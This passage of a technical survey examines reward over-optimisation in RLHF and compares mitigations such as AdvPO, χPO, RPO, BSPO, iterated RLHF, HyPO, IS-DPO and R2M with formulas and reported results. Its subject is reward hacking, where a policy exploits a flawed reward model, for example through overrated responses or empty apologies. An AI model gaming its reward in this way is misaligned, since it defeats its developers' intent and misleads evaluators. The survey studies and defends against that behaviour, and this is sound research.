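Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, estimate uncertainty without any extra reward models. A reward model turns a prompt and response into a vector $e$, called an embedding, and its last layer computes the reward as a weighted sum of the vector's entries. Pre-training on huge amounts of text shapes the embedding, but the weights in the last layer come only from the comparisons. Zhang and colleagues therefore measure how well the comparisons determine those weights in the direction of a new response:

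$$U(x,y) = b\,\sqrt{e^{\top} M^{-1} e}, \qquad M = \lambda I + \sum_{i} e_i e_i^{\top}$$

The sum runs over all responses in the preference data, $\lambda$ is a small constant that makes $M$ invertible, and $b$ sets the scale. Suppose the preference data contain 99 responses, all with the embedding (1, 0), and $\lambda = 1$. A new response with the same embedding has an uncertainty of $0.1b$, while one with the embedding (0, 1) has an uncertainty of $b$. The formula resembles the Mahalanobis distance that Miao and colleagues use to detect exploits, but it measures distance from the responses in the preference data rather than from the supervised model's output.

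Their method, AdvPO, looks for the policy that does best under the least favourable last-layer weights that the data still allow, rather than simply subtracting this uncertainty from each response's reward. The same weights apply to every response, which makes the method less pessimistic than penalising each response separately. For example, suppose a policy splits its output equally between two responses with embeddings (0, 1) and (0, −1). Both have an uncertainty of $b$, so separate penalties would lower the average reward by $b$. But any change in the weights that lowers one score raises the other by the same amount, so the average reward is certain and needs no penalty. If the policy always gives the first response, the two methods penalise it equally.

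AdvPO also compares the policy's reward with that of acceptable reference answers, such as human-written ones, to avoid becoming too cautious. Zhang and colleagues report that it reduced over-optimisation on dialogue and summarisation data and led to better policies in human-assisted evaluation. Their uncertainty formula relies on a theorem about infinitely wide networks. The formula also cannot detect a flaw that the embedding does not represent, because a flawed answer with the same embedding as a well-covered one gets the same low uncertainty.

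### Chi-squared preference optimisation

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang and colleagues build pessimism into the penalty itself. Their method, chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), changes one line of DPO. Where DPO uses the logarithm of the probability ratio $z = \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, χPO adds the ratio itself:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\phi(z_w) - \phi(z_l)]\big), \qquad \phi(z) = z + \log z$$

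The method also clips large differences inside the brackets. The new function corresponds to penalising the KL divergence plus half the chi-squared divergence. At the optimum for a given reward, $z + \log z$ equals $r/\beta$ plus a constant for each prompt. When $z$ is large, the logarithm is small by comparison, so the ratio grows roughly in proportion to the reward, rather than exponentially as it does with a KL penalty alone. If rewards span a range of $R$, no response can become more than about $1 + R/\beta$ times as likely, compared with $e^{R/\beta}$ under the KL penalty. With $R/\beta = 10$, the limits are about 11 and 22,000. The one-in-a-million response that earlier reached 50% with a reward advantage of $13.8\beta$ would reach about 0.001%.

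In the summarisation example, with C still overrated at 4, the two penalties give:

| Beta | C, KL penalty | Mean true reward | C, KL plus chi-squared | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% | 0.08 | 6.4% | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 93.5% | −0.88 | 11.8% | 0.54 |
| 0.25 | Nearly 100% | −1.00 | 22.8% | 0.49 |

With the KL penalty alone, no value of beta raises the mean true reward above about 0.49, so the combined penalty's advantage is not just that it is stronger. As beta approaches zero, though, the policy eventually concentrates on C under either penalty.

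The chi-squared divergence suits this purpose because of the error bound given earlier. With $\varepsilon$ for the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference model's responses and $C$ for $1 + \chi^2$, the average overestimate on the policy's own responses is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$. Subtracting a penalty of $\beta C$ leaves

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{C} - \beta C \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4\beta}$$

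however far the policy moves. The KL penalty provides no such limit.

Ignoring constants, Huang and colleagues prove that χPO falls short of any comparison policy by at most

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{C^*} + \beta C^* + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}$$

where $C^*$ is the coverage measure for the comparison policy. The second term is the improvement lost to caution, and the third is the remaining over-optimisation. The best beta makes the whole shortfall proportional to $\varepsilon\sqrt{C^*}$, and since $\varepsilon$ shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, halving the shortfall takes four times as many. But finding that beta requires knowing $C^*$, and Huang and colleagues know of no way to choose it from the data.

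An example with four responses illustrates the difference between DPO and χPO. A safe response has a reference probability of one half and a reward of 0.5. Two rare responses each have a reference probability of one in 20,000, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. The fourth response has the remaining probability and a reward of 0. About 14% of the time, neither rare response appears in 10,000 comparisons, and the reward model may then swap their rewards. If it does, at beta = 0.05, DPO would give 69% of its probability to the rare response whose true reward is 0, while χPO would give it 0.05%.

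DPO can still do well here with the right beta. It chooses the safe response at least 90% of the time when beta is between 0.07 and 0.23. For χPO, the range is proportionally much wider, from 0.00025 to 0.13. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate example to support their stronger claim that DPO can fail at every beta.

### What the chi-squared guarantee assumes

The theory assumes that the compared responses come from the reference model, which is often untrue, and that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. If preferences can be cyclic, so that no single reward explains them, Huang and colleagues prove that no method can achieve a single-policy guarantee. The bound also contains a factor of $e^{2R}$, which is about 22,000 when rewards span 5 points, so it is little help in estimating how many comparisons a real project needs.

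Like DPO's loss, the χPO loss depends only on the compared responses, so in the summarisation example it is equally low whether C gets 1% of the probability or 90%. The theory excludes the 90% policy by also assuming a limit on how much the implicit rewards of any two responses can differ, including responses nobody compared. With a limit of 4 points and beta = 1, C can have at most 6.4% of the probability under χPO, but 37.5% under DPO. The clipping in the loss applies only to compared pairs, so it doesn't enforce this limit for C.

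The experiments suggest that χPO still helps. Huang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on forum-post summaries and used GPT-4o to compare its summaries with a baseline. The table shows the average win rate over three random seeds.

| Beta | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
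| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

With the usual settings, a beta of 0.05 and one pass, χPO and DPO did about equally well. A poor choice of beta or training time hurt χPO much less. χPO did not completely prevent over-optimisation, since its win rate at the larger beta fell by 8.5 points between one pass and four. At the same beta, χPO also keeps the policy closer to the reference model than DPO does, so comparing them at equal betas favours χPO when the penalty is weak. Huang and colleagues call these experiments preliminary, and results from a 1-billion-parameter summariser are weak evidence about large models or long reasoning.

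The limit on probability ratios also applies to good responses. If the reference model writes an excellent proof once in 100,000 attempts, a policy that can raise probabilities only elevenfold will still almost never write it.

### Adding a supervised loss to DPO

A simpler change is to keep DPO's loss and add the ordinary supervised loss on the preferred responses. Developers had already used this combination when Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, showed that one can derive it from pessimism. Their starting point is

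$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{r}\,\Big\{\eta\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big) + \mathcal{L}(r)\Big\}$$

where $\mathcal{L}(r)$ measures how badly a reward function fits the comparisons, $\eta$ sets the degree of pessimism, and "base" is a set of baseline responses. The inner minimisation looks for a reward function that fits the comparisons but makes the policy look as bad as possible relative to the baseline. If a policy relies on response C, which nobody compared, a reward function can give C a very low score without fitting the data any worse. The policy can't gain by relying on a response whose high score the data don't support.

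Solving this directly would be impractical. Liu and colleagues swap the maximum and the minimum, which requires an assumption discussed below. For a fixed reward function, the best policy is then the familiar KL-regularised optimum, and its value is $\beta \log Z(x)$. Writing the reward in terms of that policy, as in the derivation of DPO, cancels the $\log Z(x)$ terms. Apart from a constant, what remains is

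$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) \;+\; \eta\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[-\log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

The second term is a supervised loss on the baseline responses. Liu and colleagues use the preferred responses as the baseline and call the method regularised preference optimisation (RPO).

This supervised term constrains the probability of C, which DPO leaves free. The three policies that fitted the summarisation comparisons equally well gave C probabilities of 2%, 37.5% and 90%. A judge prefers A in 73% of comparisons and B in 27%, so the preferred responses contain A and B in those proportions. The supervised loss on these responses is 0.60, 1.05 and 2.88 for the three policies, and it is lowest when C gets no probability. Changing beta would not constrain C in this way, because for a given comparison beta changes only the size of DPO's update, while the supervised term changes its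 direction.

The swap is valid if, for example, the set of possible reward functions is convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of any two members. Huang and colleagues argue that large language models don't meet such conditions and that the method can then fail. Their four-response example allows only two reward functions, which differ in which rare response is worth 1. If neither rare response appears in the comparisons, both functions fit the data equally well and give the same supervised loss, so the supervised term can't prevent a wrong choice. If the average of the two functions were allowed, both rare responses would score 0.5. At beta = 0.05, the policy would then choose the safe response over 99.9% of the time, and the supervised term would favour this solution.

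Liu and colleagues tested RPO on two 7-billion-parameter chat models, "beta", based on Mistral, and "gemma", based on Gemma. They used the training setups of the Zephyr models, which other developers had trained with DPO. They had GPT-4 compare answers to held-out prompts from the preference data, and they also scored the models on two chat benchmarks.

| Measure | Beta, DPO | Beta, RPO | Gemma, DPO | Gemma, RPO |
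|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison on 150 prompts | 44.0% | 56.0% | 46.0% | 54.0% |
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 7.28 | 7.38 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | 21.2% | 23.3% | 15.4% | 15.5% |

Every difference favours RPO, but most are small. With 150 comparisons, the 95% margin of error is about 8 points, so neither direct comparison clearly rules out chance. RPO also kept the preferred responses more probable during training, but this is weak evidence of less over-optimisation because the supervised term trains the policy to do that. Liu and colleagues also report gains on school maths, science questions and short programming tasks, but they tested chat models, not models trained to reason at length.

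The supervised term adds almost no computation. But it pulls the policy toward the preferred responses even when they are mediocre, so a large $\eta$ would turn preference training back into imitation. Liu and colleagues used an $\eta$ of only 0.005.

### Estimating which tokens the data support

The methods so far also change the reward or penalty for well-covered responses. Dai and colleagues try to penalise only responses outside the preference data. Their method, behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO), works token by token. They keep the reward model's original next-token layer and train it on the responses in the preference data, alongside the layer that computes the reward. The same network can then estimate how likely each token of a new response would be in that data. A token counts as unsupported if this probability is below one in 10,000.

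BSPO applies the penalty through PPO's value function. Whenever the policy writes an unsupported token, the training code sets the value function's target there to −15, which is below any value a response could have. The value function learns to predict this low value, and PPO makes the policy less likely to choose that token. Supported tokens keep their ordinary targets. Dai and colleagues prove that, with exact estimates, training converges to the policy with the highest proxy reward among those that use only supported tokens.

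To check whether support predicts accuracy, they paired responses from ordinary PPO policies with responses from the initial model, and compared the proxy's rankings with the gold model's. Across three runs, the proxy ranked 72% to 76% of pairs correctly when the responses were supported, about the same as on its test set, but only 58% to 62% when they were unsupported. Unsupported responses became more common as training went on. This is direct evidence for the explanation that Gao, Schulman and Hilton favoured but did not test, that a proxy becomes less accurate as the policy moves away from the proxy's training data.

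In the main experiments, Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B on proxy reward models of 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters, with a gold model of 8 billion. With BSPO, gold reward kept rising for all three proxies and ended higher than with any other method. Most of the other methods over-optimised, including a KL penalty and ensembles of four reward models. One method held the proxy reward just below the level at which gold reward had begun to fall in earlier runs. Gold reward kept changing even while the proxy reward stayed there, so a proxy score that is safe in one run may not be safe in another. BSPO also remained stable at KL divergences where runs with a KL penalty had already declined, which suggests that the responses the data cover are not the same as those near the reference model.

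A separate test used GPT-4o as the judge and a reward model trained on the original preference labels. The table shows how often each policy beat the initial model.

| Training | Step 79 | Step 158 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| PPO with the minimum of an ensemble | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

The ensemble prevented most of the decline but gained little, while BSPO kept improving. BSPO's published algorithm also includes a KL penalty, which may explain part of its advantage over plain PPO.

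Training the extra layer barely affects the reward model's accuracy and adds little computation. The main drawback is that a single unusual token makes a good answer count as unsupported, which limits improvement. If each token had an independent 0.1% chance of falling below the threshold, only 74% of 300-token answers would be fully supported. Thresholds between one in 10,000 and one in a million worked well, but improvement was slower at one in 1,000 and at one in 10 million.

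Token probabilities can also miss a new kind of response made of familiar parts. Every token may be plausible in a summary that contains an invented detail. Repeated headings become easy to predict after the first few, so they would probably count as supported. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that BSPO assumes the reward model has learned the preferences correctly within the data, and that an unfamiliar prompt may have no supported response. Their policies were limited to 512 tokens, far fewer than many reasoning models write.

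### A comparison between methods

Dai and colleagues also compared BSPO with DPO and with RPO, which adds a supervised loss to DPO, again starting from Alpaca-7B. Each figure is the win rate of the method in its row.

| | Against the initial model | Against PPO | Against BSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 65.9% | 62.3% | 26.3% |
| RPO | 70.6% | 66.6% | 29.7% |

Both DPO and RPO beat the over-optimised PPO policy but lost clearly to BSPO. Dai and colleagues attribute much of BSPO's lead to the general difference between training on new samples and training on a fixed set of comparisons. New samples alone can't explain the lead, since PPO used them too and lost to DPO. But their standard PPO had no KL penalty, so we can't tell from these results how much of BSPO's lead over DPO a well-tuned KL penalty would have achieved without any estimate of support.

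## What changes when the preference data are refreshed or reweighted?

Pessimistic methods keep a policy away from responses that the data don't cover, but developers can instead collect data on those responses. Iterated RLHF does this by repeating the whole training cycle, starting with new comparisons of the current policy's responses. Updating only the reference model leaves the reward model's errors in place.

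### What new comparisons add

In the summarisation example, the optimal policy at beta = 1 gives the overrated response C a probability of 37.5%. If judges compare 1,000 pairs sampled from this policy, about 470 will contain C and either A or B, compared with only about 39 if the pairs come from the reference model. The judges usually reject C, so its score falls from 4 to about −1. With the corrected score, the optimal policy at the same beta gives C a probability of 0.4%, and mean true reward rises from 0.08 to 0.72.

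The policy has moved to the responses that the reward model overrates most, so judges who compare its samples see the most damaging errors. Once the new data correct these errors, the new policy rarely produces C, and only about 8 of the next 1,000 pairs would compare it with another response. A reward model trained only on those pairs might overrate C again, and the policy could return to it.

### Four rounds of iterated RLHF

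Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured how over-optimisation changes over four rounds of RLHF. Their policy was a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, and most of their reward models had 70 million. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled responses to 1,000 AlpacaFarm instructions per round. Each round ended with 6,000 steps of PPO at a beta of 0.0001, which is almost no KL penalty. They ran nearly every setup with eight random seeds.

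In the first round, gold reward collapsed at high KL divergence and became negative beyond about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive beyond that point in every setup that restarted the policy from the supervised model. The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed with each round, but most setups improved little after the third. All setups still showed some over-optimisation after four rounds.

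Part of this improvement could come from having more data, since Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found that extra comparisons reduce over-optimisation even when they all come from the initial policy. But extra data can't explain all of it, because training each reward model on only the latest round's comparisons kept the dataset from growing, and the fourth round still did much better than the first. Training on all the comparisons so far did better still, especially between 50 and 200 nats. A random sample from all rounds, with the total held constant, did only slightly better than the latest round alone, so the advantage of keeping all the comparisons seems to come mostly from the larger dataset.

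Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the reward models from different rounds. With the small reward models, averaging their scores or their weights did no better than using the latest one. With reward models of 160 million parameters, using the average or minimum score gave results close to those from training on all the data.

Restarting from the supervised model in every round was also the most reliable choice of starting policy. When each round continued from the previous policy, mean gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, although the same way of sampling comparisons had worked well with restarts. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy. Even a corrected reward model can't reinforce good answers that the policy no longer writes. Starting from a blend of earlier weights improved the average result, but the runs that had over-optimised badly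 did not recover.

### Why the gains shrink

Some of the diminishing returns come from the procedure itself. If developers keep all the data and collect rounds of equal size, the second round doubles the number of comparisons, while the fourth increases it by only a third. Each successful correction also leaves fewer large errors to find when the next policy is trained.

Repeating the cycle may never remove the remaining errors. Ideally, it would reach a reward model that stays the same when developers retrain it on responses from the policy it produced. Wolf and colleagues cite a theorem that repeated retraining converges quickly to such a reward model if a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's responses. RLHF generally violates this condition. For example, suppose the reference model makes two responses equally likely, and retraining changes the difference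 in their scores from 0.01 to −0.01. At a beta of 0.0001, the optimal policy moves practically all its probability from one response to the other.

The experiment also measured how much the distributions of proxy and gold scores differed after both were rescaled to the same mean and variance. In every round, the difference grew again once the policy had moved far enough from the reference model, and it grew fastest in the first round. A retrained reward model is reliable near the responses that judges have just compared, but the next policy can move beyond those too.

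These results come from very small models. The gold model makes no labelling errors by construction, so the experiment can't show how well iterated RLHF works when judges repeat the same bias in every round.

### What unlabelled samples can do

Sampling from the current policy can help even if nobody labels the samples. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, explain why by asking how much of the response space the data must cover. They assume that the compared responses come from the reference model, which was not the case in the SafeRLHF runs of Xu and colleagues. They measure coverage by the largest ratio of policy to reference probability:

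$$C = \max_{x,\,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Global coverage means this ratio stays below some limit for every possible policy. Local coverage requires this only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference model.

Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage. Their counterexample has three responses, and the reference model never produces the third. Suppose DPO's implicit rewards for the two covered responses are both 0.1 too low. The difference between them is still correct, so the policy fits the comparisons perfectly. But at beta = 0.1, each covered response has only $e^{-0.1/0.1}$, or 37%, of its optimal probability. The remaining 63% goes to the third response, so the policy's KL divergence from the reference model is infinite.

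PPO computes the KL penalty on the policy's own samples, which limits how far its optimum can move. The optimal policy must do at least as well on the penalised objective as the reference model, which pays no penalty. Its penalty therefore can't exceed the reward it gains. If all scores lie between $-R$ and $R$, this gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{2R}{\beta}$$

so local coverage within that distance is enough. In both cases, the shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to $C$ times the root-mean-square reward error on the reference model's responses. PPO has the better guarantee because its $C$ covers fewer policies.

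The difference depends on assuming that a reward model's scores are bounded, while DPO's implicit rewards are not. Song and colleagues justify this by noting that developers routinely clip or normalise scores. They also show that DPO would have the same guarantee if it could exclude every policy beyond the KL limit. The local guarantee can also be very weak. With scores between −1 and 1 and beta = 0.1, the limit is 20 nats, which allows a policy to make a response 485 million times as likely as it was under the reference model. The theory explains why on-policy samples help, but it doesn't show that PPO is safe at the betas developers use.

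Song and colleagues propose hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO) to give DPO some of the same protection. It keeps the DPO loss on the fixed comparisons and adds a KL penalty computed on fresh samples from the policy. These samples don't need labels or a reward model. The table shows results for Pythia models trained to summarise forum posts, averaged over three seeds, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, HyPO | KL divergence, DPO | KL divergence, HyPO |
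|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | 42.2% | 46.4% | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| 2.8B | 44.4% | 50.5% | 69.0 | 49.0 |

HyPO raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 26.0 to 30.7, while DPO raised it to 28.4. On MT-Bench, DPO lowered the model's score from 8.10 to 7.75, and HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. These results support the idea that DPO does worse because it computes no penalty on the responses the policy generates. But HyPO adds this penalty to the one implicit in DPO, so some of the gain may come from stronger regularisation overall. Song and colleagues note that PPO still achieved higher win rates on summaries.

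Unlabelled samples can show that a policy has moved away from the reference model, but not whether its new responses are better. Song and colleagues describe a case where the new responses are better. Suppose a model represents three responses by the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and starts by giving each a probability of one third. Judges compare only the first two and prefer the second, with a reward difference of 1. If reward is a weighted sum of the features, the third response must have a higher reward still. At beta = 1, the optimal probabilities are 9%, 24% and 67%, so both compared responses lose probability to the one nobody compared. This is an improvement if quality really follows the features. Otherwise it is exploitation, and a new label is needed to determine which it is.

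### Reweighting the comparisons

New labels cost money, and sampling from the policy takes compute. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* tries to avoid both by giving more weight to old comparisons that resemble the current policy's output. Its main method, IS-DPO, multiplies the update for each comparison by

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} \times \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

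One way to reweight the preference data is to compute, for each of the two responses in a comparison, the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the reference model, and weight the comparison by the product of the two ratios. If the policy is twice as likely as the reference model to write the preferred response and three times as likely to write the other, the comparison gets a weight of six. When the responses were sampled from the reference model and the two models can produce the same responses, the weighted average equals, in expectation, the average over pairs sampled from the current policy.

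The weights are meant to repair DPO's implicit penalty. Let $\rho$ be the difference between the log ratios of the two responses. Near the start of training, the DPO loss for one comparison is approximately

$$\log 2 - \frac{\beta}{2}\rho + \frac{\beta^2}{8}\rho^2$$

The squared term discourages large differences. On pairs sampled from the current policy, it pushes the policy in the same direction as a KL penalty would. On fixed pairs, it does so only while the policy is close to the reference model. Once the policy moves away, reweighting the pairs brings the squared term back into agreement with the KL penalty.

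### Why the weights become unstable

An example with two responses shows how reweighting can make the data less informative. Suppose the reference model gives a common response a probability of 99% and a rare one 1%, and the data contain 100 responses sampled from the reference model. The table below shows how the weights change as the policy shifts toward the rare response. The last column gives the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted responses that would be about as informative.

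| Policy's probability of the rare response | Weight of the rare response | Weight of the common response | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.91 | 55 |
| 50% | 50 | 0.51 | 4 |
| 90% | 90 | 0.10 | 1.2 |

For 100 examples, the effective sample size is $100/(1 + \chi^2)$, where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence. If the policy gives the rare response a probability of 50%, a single example of it counts as much as 99 examples of the common response, and one wrong label on it could decide the result. The problem is worse for comparisons because each pair's weight is the product of two ratios. At the same 50%, 10,000 pairs would have an effective sample size of only about 16. Long responses also make the weights less stable. If each of 100 tokens becomes 5% more likely, the whole response becomes 132 times as likely.

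There is also a 37% chance that the 100 samples don't include the rare response at all. In that case, reweighting the samples gives no information about half of what the policy now writes. If the reference model never produces the response, even an unlimited sample won't help.

IS-DPO caps the weights. A low cap keeps training stable but moves the weighted data back toward the original mixture. Among several caps tested, a middle value gave the highest win rate, about 92%. The logarithm of that cap was 1, so the cap was about 2.7 if the logarithm is natural.

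### What reweighting achieved

The main experiment trained Llama 3.2 3B on forum-post summaries and used a gold reward model for both the labels and the final judgements. At a beta of 0.01, DPO and most of its variants reached their best win rate after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined. IS-DPO kept improving or levelled off, and its KL divergence stayed near 30 nats. χPO also avoided the decline. At a beta of 0.1, IS-DPO moved further from the reference model than the other methods and won more often, so staying closer to the reference model doesn't fully explain its advantage.

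The results on general instructions and dialogue were more mixed. RPO is the method that adds a supervised loss to DPO.

| Method | Dialogue, GPT-4 win rate | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.1% | 5.81% | 5.39 |
| RPO | 66.5% | 5.77% | 5.29 |
| χPO | 67.2% | 6.85% | 5.09 |
| IS-DPO | 74.0% | 6.33% | 5.44 |

The explanation given for IS-DPO's stability is that it stops training early. DPO tends to lower the probability of both compared responses. If each falls to a tenth of its reference probability, the comparison's weight falls to 0.01 and it has almost no further effect. IS-DPO therefore slows training as this displacement grows, and it needs no validation set to decide when to stop.

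Reweighting can slow the policy's drift, but it doesn't reverse it. In the summarisation example, the good policy gives C a probability of 2% and the bad one gives it 90%, yet both have the same DPO loss. The weighted loss is 0.46 for the good policy and 0.005 for the bad one, because the bad policy hardly ever writes the compared responses. Unless training treats each weight as a constant, it can lower the loss by shrinking the weights, which moves the policy toward the bad one.

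### Reweighting the reward model's training data

Off-policy corrected reward modelling (Ackermann et al., 2025) applies the same idea to a separate reward model. As the policy changes, developers retrain the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to those whose responses the current policy is more likely to produce.

Reweighting the comparisons to match the policy's current responses can help when a reward model is too simple to be accurate everywhere. Suppose judges prefer longer answers up to 300 words and shorter ones beyond that, and 90% of the comparisons involve answers below 300 words. A reward model that can only favor longer answers at every length or shorter answers at every length will learn to favor longer ones. Once the policy writes mostly 400-word answers, the other 10% of comparisons get most of the weight, and the retrained model favors shorter answers.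 A more flexible reward model could learn both preferences from the unweighted data, so reweighting would change it less. If none of the comparisons involved answers above 300 words, reweighting would not correct the error in either model.

### Showing the reward model the policy's hidden states

R2M, the method in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, updates the reward model at every training step without new labels. The reward model gets additional information from the policy's hidden states, the vectors the policy computes while processing a prompt and response. A small attention module combines these vectors with the reward model's own representation before the last layer computes the score. The hidden states' share of the combined representation grows during training, up to 30% or 40%.

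After each policy update, R2M treats the highest-scoring response to each prompt as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as dispreferred. It trains the attention module and the scoring layer on these pairs and keeps the rest of the reward model frozen. An extra loss term widens the differences between scores, because responses to the same prompt become more alike as training goes on.

The table compares GRPO with a frozen reward model, with updates to the scoring layer alone, and with R2M. The chat scores are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and GPT-4 judged the summaries.

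| Training | Qwen2.5 3B, chat | Llama 3 8B, chat | Pythia 2.8B, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.5% | 22.9% | 42.3% |
| Frozen reward model | 22.7% | 29.5% | 75.2% |
| Scoring layer updated | 23.5% | 32.0% | 67.0% |
| R2M | 25.8% | 35.6% | 81.0% |

R2M did best on every task, and the hidden states seem to matter. In a similar Llama experiment with RLOO, a relative of GRPO, replacing them with random noise lowered the score from 34.5% to 25.4%, below the 28.4% with a frozen reward model. Updating the scoring layer on the reward model's own rankings helped a little in chat but made summaries worse.

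The evidence that R2M reduces over-optimisation is less direct. The reward model's accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback comparisons rose from 72.3% to 77.4% with Qwen's hidden states and 78.6% with Llama's. But those comparisons come from the original dataset, so they don't measure its accuracy on the trained policy's responses. The paper also proves a tighter upper bound on reward error for R2M than for a frozen reward model. A tighter bound doesn't guarantee a lower error, and the term that grows with the policy's drift is the same in both bounds.

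R2M also has no independent check on its mistakes, because it trains on its own rankings. In one of the paper's examples, the policy learned to apologise. If one of eight responses to a prompt contains an apology, a reward model that scores apologies too highly may well rank it first, and R2M would then use it as the preferred response in the next update. The hidden states might help separate empty apologies from good answers, but the label in that update would still mark the apology as preferred.
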